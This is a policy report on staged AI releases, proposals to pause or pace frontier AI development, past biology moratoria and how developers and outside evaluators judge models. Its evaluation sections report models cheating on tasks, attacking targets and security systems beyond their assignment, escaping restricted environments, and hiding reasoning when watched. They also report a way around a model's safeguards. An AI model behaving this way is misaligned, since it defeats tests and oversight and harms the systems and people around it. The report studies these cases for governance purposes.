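The author has the better argument about monitoring, but rotation would solve little if the same sort of organization qualified every time. A neutral board might help if it reserved places for smaller organizations and restricted early access to security work. Deciding what ordinary users should receive afterwards is harder. Promising them the unrestricted model would remove early users' privilege, but it would also let any buyer obtain the hacking skills that justified the delay.

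### When a failed step stops the next

The advisory phase of the proposed standard would let developers release a model even if everyone in the group considered it unsafe, but the later phase could stop them. A staged release is a conditional commitment only if failing one step would prevent the next.

Suppose a developer promises to widen access only if the first 10,000 uses bring no serious incident. A model that causes an incident once in 1,000 uses would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing. One that causes an incident once in 10,000 uses would pass 37 percent of the time, and would then cause about 10,000 incidents in 100 million uses. The rule would almost certainly stop the more dangerous model, whereas a fixed timetable would release both.

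The developer would also have to say what happens after a failure. If it could restart the count freely, the second model would have a 75 percent chance of passing within three attempts, even if the developer repaired nothing. A stricter rule might require a repair that outsiders could check, followed by a longer trial.

The recent releases met this standard only in part.

| Step | Condition for taking it | Who judged |
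|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2, November 2019 | No fixed condition, though OpenAI said that misuse would affect its timing | OpenAI |
| Public release of a Mythos-class model, June 2026 | Safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse | Anthropic |
| First release of Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards sufficient for a model at the Critical level | OpenAI |
| Astra for paying users generally, September 2026 | None announced beyond those for the first release | OpenAI |
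| Release under the later phase of the Glasswing standard | Possibly the approval of a large majority of early users | The early users |

Anthropic's condition had some effect, because the company kept Mythos Preview off general sale while it considered its safeguards too weak. But it never defined "strong enough" in a way outsiders could check, or promised to wait until a particular share of the flaws had been fixed. OpenAI's framework also required sufficient safeguards before Astra's first release. But OpenAI announced a timetable for extending access from chosen organizations to paying users, and named no finding that would interrupt it. It later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

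## Proposals to stop or slow development, and the record of past pauses

A developer that releases a model in stages can still train the next one at full speed. People who think the danger begins with development have proposed halting it or limiting its pace. Their proposals differ in what they would restrict, how long the restriction would last, what would end it and who would enforce it.

### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

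In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading lab paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced an AI company, xAI, that July.

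The signatories proposed a minimum length for the pause but no standard for the safety rules, so the labs could have waited six months, agreed on nothing and resumed training. It was also unclear how anyone would know whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

By contrast, the institute's October 2025 statement, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition has no end date and would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement names nobody to decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. It also does not define which training runs count as developing superintelligence,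 which is a serious gap if a lab could get there by steadily improving an ordinary commercial model.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to ban training another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate they cite. People could go on using existing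 models.

The coalition would enforce the treaty mainly by controlling chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower training limit and four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster would therefore be a slow way to break the ban. But algorithms keep improving, which lets developers achieve more with the same number of operations, so the treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. This prohibition is probably the hardest part to verify, because researchers can work out an idea for a better algorithm with very few chips.

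The halt might last decades, until developers could build superintelligence without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it.

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. The letter asks for the means to slow development but sets no threshold or date for using them. This may be why so many people with different views could sign it and why OpenAI and Anthropic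 publicly supported it.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, read the letter as implying that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with it. They are uncertain about this, and favor preparations that would have few downsides if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies pace their work, with "little setup time". If so, only a decision about when to slow down is missing, and the letter leaves that to others.

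### A waiting period before a model builds its successor

By November 2026, two of the leading companies had proposed restricting AI development without halting it. In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei proposed a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He thinks current models cannot build a successor without human help but may soon be able to. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from AI doing AI research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

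Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, which applies to each new model that "advances the frontier" (quoted in Lotz) and exempts safety research.

As a simplified example of the rod's effect, suppose a model takes six months to build its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. Five generations would take 11.6 months, the fifth of them only 11 days. A 14-day wait before each generation would stretch the total to 13.9 months, and a 90-day wait to 26.4 months. The wait matters least at first, when a generation takes half a year, but it prevents the cycle from ever becoming shorter than the wait itself. Developers could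 complete at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait.

These figures assume that all work on the successor stops during the wait, but staff and older models could continue it, so the actual delay would be shorter. The exemption for safety research could shorten it further, because an experiment may make a model both more reliable and more capable. Somebody would have to decide which experiments qualify and which models advance the frontier, and at Anthropic the company itself decides.

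The second of these definitions also affects competition. If every developer had to wait, the leader would keep much of its lead. But if a law used Anthropic's wording, a company whose new model only matched the frontier might not have to wait, and could gain up to 90 days on the leader with each generation. Amodei would presumably want to avoid this, given how short he thinks the leads are. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted that Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one he recommends for everybody. Amodei said the company might lengthen it.

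Amodei also wants to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards, backed by mandatory testing. The critics quoted by Freedom Bunker object to the power this would create. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei had much to say about aligning AI but didn't address how to align the officials with the power to stop it, and that established labs with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports most of the proposals, has nearly the opposite worry. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks what would make the assessments and tests effective, since a company that wanted to game them probably could.

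### Capability limits and perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable models become, regardless of how fast they improve. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. First, developers should agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise them as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing and why.

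They want to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Over a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

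L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores mean better predictions.

On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1 over these models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

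That ignorance is Pachocki's main reason for using perplexity. A test for hacking detects only hacking, whereas perplexity has tended to fall before many kinds of new abilities appeared. Developers can also calculate it during pre-training, long before they decide on a release. Pachocki wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on a concrete advance in monitoring that developers must make before they cross it. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

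Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second has a lower perplexity although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies also train on different data and test on different texts. Pachocki reported scores on OpenAI's internal codebase, which no other developer can use. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that labs' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

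The measure also misses abilities a model gains after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. This strongly supports Altman and Brockman's plan to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, but the limit would then depend on those evaluations too.

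Developers now try to make the score as low as possible, but a developer close to a binding limit would prefer a higher score. It could get one by choosing test passages that its model predicts badly, or by holding back some useful data until post-training. An outside body would probably have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test.

Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not specified where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Altman described the limits as a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI had been more definite about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It suggested limiting the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per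 year, and expected to need an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | How long | What would end it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The date | The labs, or failing that governments |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
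| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | The ability to build it safely | A coalition led by the US and China, through control of chips |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for the tools | Not specified | Not specified | Governments |
| Amodei's waiting period, 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to build more capable ones | 60 to 90 days per model; 14 in Anthropic's trial | The date, unless an agency extends it | Law; in the trial, Anthropic |
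| OpenAI's capability limits, 2026 | Development beyond agreed levels | Until developers meet the condition | For the first limit, proof that people can monitor the models | Not specified |

### What extra time could buy

Most of these proposals assume that safety work needs time to catch up. Anthropic's training delay offers some evidence for this, since the company says the time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But engineers already know how to fix most security flaws once they find them, whereas nobody knows how to ensure that a system much smarter than its makers will do what they want, or how long it would take to find out. A six-month pause could end without an answer, which is why Scher and colleagues allow for a pause of decades.

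Opponents of a pause argue that it would keep safety researchers working on weaker models than they need to study. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez answers a related worry by pointing out that everyone could keep using and studying today's models while developers stopped building stronger ones. This is a good reply for dangers that already exist in a milder form, such as agents that exceed their instructions, but it is less convincing for dangers that appear only in more capable models, since a pause would delay both the dangers and their discovery.

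### Computing power that accumulates

A pause on training does not necessarily stop chip production. If the computing power available for the largest training run kept growing fourfold each year during a pause, the first run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the last one before it, and the first run after a three-year pause could be 64 times as large. Without the pause, developers would have reached that size in steps and had a chance to notice problems at each step. This is known as the overhang argument, and it also applies to algorithms if researchers keep improving them during the pause.

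One reply is that chip production would probably slow down, because companies buy chips expecting to sell better models. Another is that governments could lift the limit gradually. If they let the maximum size of a training run double every three months after a three-year pause, developers would need 18 months to scale up 64-fold. That would restore the intermediate steps, but the authorities would have to keep enforcing the limit just when developers had the most unused chips and most wanted to use them. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by controlling both chips and research from the start. A short voluntary pause lacks those controls, though the jump after it would also be small.

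### Rivals that do not stop

A country that pauses alone can lose its advantage to a rival, just as a lab that waits alone can in the two-lab game. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else was bound to, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

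However, a follower that catches up will not necessarily go further. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier forward much by itself, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights its developer published in November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one ranking, the Respan Index. A single index can overstate a model's ability, but Amodei's proposed law would bind only American labs, and nobody could recall Kimi's published weights.

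Amodei rejects a complete stop for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. This question is useful to put to any opponent of a pause, because someone who objects only that rivals would continue should welcome a pause that binds the rivals too. Amodei's second and third reasons would apply even under such an agreement, so he might still oppose it.

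A pause could bind rivals only if each side could see what the other was doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws a comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but not underground. It also criticizes Amodei for using SALT, the American and Soviet limits on missiles, as a model. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but from outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues therefore propose sending inspectors inside and eventually building tamper-resistant monitors into the chips. Both countries would have to accept foreign inspectors in some of their most sensitive buildings.

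Neither government seemed close to this in September 2026. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's first call to slow down with "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two countries did agree that month on a hotline for AI incidents. The hotline could build some trust, but telling a rival about an accident takes much less trust than letting it inspect your chips.

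### Stopping now or stopping on a condition

In the months after the 2023 letter, some people who took the risk of catastrophe seriously argued for a conditional pause instead of an immediate one. Under their plan, regulations would turn if-then commitments into a legal duty to stop once a model reached a certain level in standard tests.

They thought this would win much wider support, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system and disagree only about which systems are dangerous. It would also be easier to introduce, since developers would not have to give up anything they were already doing. The pause would come later, when researchers had more capable models to study and the public had more evidence of danger. It might also last longer, because more people would understand the reason for it.

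Critics replied that laws and treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that waited for clear evidence would start too late. They also doubted that anyone could define when the risk of disaster becomes too high, and preferred to ban very large models until there was a regulator that could judge them. Defenders of the conditional plan answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was itself a criterion, and a worse one than a test of what a model can do. One suggestion was to pause once an AI agent could complete at least ten of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

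Both sides wanted governments to begin work at once, so they were closer than they sounded. They differed over what developers should be allowed to do in the meantime, and events since support each side in part. Three years later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no law obliged the company to stop training, as the critics had feared. But willingness to slow down had grown along with the evidence, at least inside the industry, though the president remained unpersuaded. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter that would have been hard to imagine in 2023.

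A conditional pause also fails if the tests detect the danger too late. Easy tests are reassuring only as long as models fail them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore suggests preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could run in principle. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, and if nobody has prepared one by the time a model passes the easy tests, the developer must either wait indefinitely or guess whether the model is dangerous.

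Better models may also be harder to test. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Pachocki expects this kind of awareness to keep growing as perplexity falls. If he is right, proving monitorability will be harder for a developer that waits until it nears a limit to try.

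Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level would help, but a lower threshold also stops more harmless models, and a conditional pause with a very wide margin differs little from an immediate one. The choice between them depends largely on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. A conditional pause will stop fewer harmless models if these abilities develop gradually and tests can track them. But if they can appear between one training run and the next, only a limit that applies before training will stop them in time.

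### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

Biologists have stopped lines of research several times because of possible dangers. They agreed among themselves to stop in 1974, and they stopped in 2014 because the US government withdrew funding.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

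As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The group still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the original fears had been too great. Researchers have since used the technique in a great many experiments, none of which is known to have caused an epidemic.

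The moratorium worked quickly because the researchers could describe exactly which experiments to avoid and soon found a way to contain the danger. They were also a fairly small group who relied on public grants and on each other's good opinion. A biologist who waited seven months might lose a discovery to a rival, but not billions of dollars in sales. Genentech, one of the first companies to build a business on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

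Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria. Restricted computing environments serve a similar purpose, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs, and developers intend to release their models to customers. The narrow scope of the 1974 request may be easier to copy. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would stop only one use of a new model, but it is much harder to tell which experiments count as capability research than which use a tumor virus.

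The scientists at Asilomar were also judging their own work, and not everyone accepted their conclusions. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council let the experiments go ahead in early 1977, after a panel of residents had studied the matter and recommended extra safeguards.

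### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17

The 2014 pause covered experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that could make dangerous viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last while the government assessed the risks and benefits and wrote a new policy.

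The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the exempted work was meant to help develop treatments, which shows how hard it was to define the dangerous experiments without including useful ones. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, just over three years after it began, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for a panel to review risky proposals before funding.

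The pause therefore ended when a new review process was ready, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. In effect, case-by-case approval replaced the moratorium. Critics complained that the reviews were secret, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until his administration had written a stricter policy.

The funding pause is in some ways a more realistic precedent for AI than Asilomar, because the experts disagreed sharply and the government had to impose it. The government could do that by withholding grants, but frontier AI companies raise their own money, so a government would need a law to pause them, or control over something else they depend on, such as chips. The pause also left privately funded and foreign laboratories free to continue. That gap matters much more in AI, where private companies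 do most of the leading work.

The two pauses show that researchers can stop a well-defined type of work for months or a few years, and both led to rules for resuming it. Neither tested what would happen if companies had to give up large revenues for years while competitors abroad carried on.

### What the public and experts say they want

Polls usually find majorities in favor of slowing AI down, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of profound risks to society. It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 percent said yes. That same month, the research group Rethink Priorities worded the question differently in a poll of about 2,400 American adults and found 51 percent in favor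 and 25 percent against.

The Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published the 2025 statement. A combined 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. More recently, Rodriguez reported that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, though someone can think so and still oppose any particular law to slow it down.

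Expert opinion is more divided. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Scher and colleagues cite the finding that 38 percent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. But the survey also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

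The researchers gave those answers three years ago, before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The signatures on the July 2026 letter suggest that opinion has moved since, but they cannot show how far, because employees chose whether to sign and the letter did not record how many declined.

None of these questions asked people what they would give up. Someone who supports a pause in a survey might change their mind if it meant waiting longer for a medical treatment, or if China did not take part. Others might feel strongly enough to change their vote, but a simple percentage does not distinguish them from people who had never thought about the subject before being asked. This would be a practical problem under the 2025 statement, because the prohibition could end only with strong public support. The two polls of April 2023 differed by 18 points on much the same proposal, so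 the wording of the question might determine whether that condition was met.

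## How companies, outside testers and governments have judged frontier models

Someone has to decide whether a developer has met the condition for ending a pause or passed the test for releasing a model. For frontier models, the judges so far have been the developers' own staff, outside testers invited by the developer, evaluators who work inside the company, and governments. New laws may add private auditors. These judges differ in what they can see, how long they have, who pays them, what they may publish and whether they can stop a release.

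### The developer's own staff

A developer's staff know the most about a model. They have its training records, can test it for months, and hear what it did when colleagues used it. They also depend on the company for their pay, and many own shares in it.

OpenAI's staff, for example, judged that all three models in the GPT-5.6 family reached the company's High threshold for hacking and for biological and chemical danger, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). None reached it for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. These findings affected the launch because OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards for models at the High level. OpenAI itself also decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

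Companies sometimes stop a release after their own tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders see these decisions but seldom the reasoning behind them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By November, METR estimated that this was happening.

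### Outside testers by invitation

OpenAI invited METR to test Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. It gave METR access to the finished model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's unedited written reasoning. METR (2026) published its results on 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI's system card.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, for instance by finding hidden information about the correct answer instead of solving the problem. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

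| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a rule required extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, or one working week. Sol would fall below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it under either of the other two methods. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model will do the work it was given. But it could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

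Although its test gave no clear answer, the outside tester concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It had to rely instead on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Its conclusion agreed with OpenAI's, and there is no sign that it changed the launch.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that this review would only protect confidential information, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

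The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, but British law gives it no power to demand a model or delay its release. It was therefore in much the same position as METR when it tested GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulated tests, a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

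In OpenAI's own simulation, Sol attacked the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none, the reverse of AISI's ranking. Both results can be right, because the tasks were different. OpenAI's figures alone would have suggested that Astra, the newer model, was much better at staying within its limits. AISI's main contribution was to try a different test, and its figures suggest that which model does better depends on the situation.

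AISI published these results 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra, and OpenAI did not withdraw the model. News of the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra emerged the same day, but reports attributed the hold to internal tests, so it isn't evidence that AISI's findings had any effect.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

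Under these terms, METR can publish without asking permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Organizations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish freely.

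Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would have embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match him. OpenAI has had outsiders examine its monitoring, but in October UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described OpenAI's plan for embedded evaluators as a promise.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought this comparison worked against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get large rotating teams with decades of established procedure behind them, whereas six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A bank examiner also represents an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only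 publish what it finds. Anthropic chose METR, but a bank does not choose its regulator. METR accepts no payment for its work, so it avoids one of the conflicts of interest that affected the auditors in Gujarat, but it still has the conflict of being chosen by the company it examines.

METR had already been working inside Anthropic on a review that the company describes as separate from the embedded program. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They wanted to know how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the speedup was due to AI. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger stricter duties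 if automation is plausibly among the reasons.

Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR estimated about 2 overall, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so whether Anthropic is judged to have crossed it depends largely on who bears the burden of proof.

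The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report gave different impressions of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic described it as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

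METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in what she described as her own reading of the report, writing that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

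An invited tester with access only to the model could not have discovered this. METR found it by comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. Readers cannot repeat the comparison because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to remove anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

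Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable and would apply to any evaluator who studies how a company makes progress. The narrower categories in the October agreement may leave Anthropic less room to redact, but information about model architecture can still be sensitive and essential to a finding.

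METR's review did not clearly change any decision. Amodei said the next training run was being delayed to improve security and alignment, and that releases were on hold because of the state of Anthropic's misuse classifiers. McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stood in relation to its policy. Even if Anthropic had agreed that it had crossed the threshold, its policy would have required a delay only under certain conditions, such as a significant lead over its competitors.

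### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government is the only outside body known to have taken a frontier model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, after weeks of testing in which the government, AISI and private groups tried to defeat Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national.

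The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on sensitive goods and technology. These controls can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore applied to foreign customers living in the country and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

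The order barred only foreigners from using the two models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models worldwide.

It was less clear what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws.

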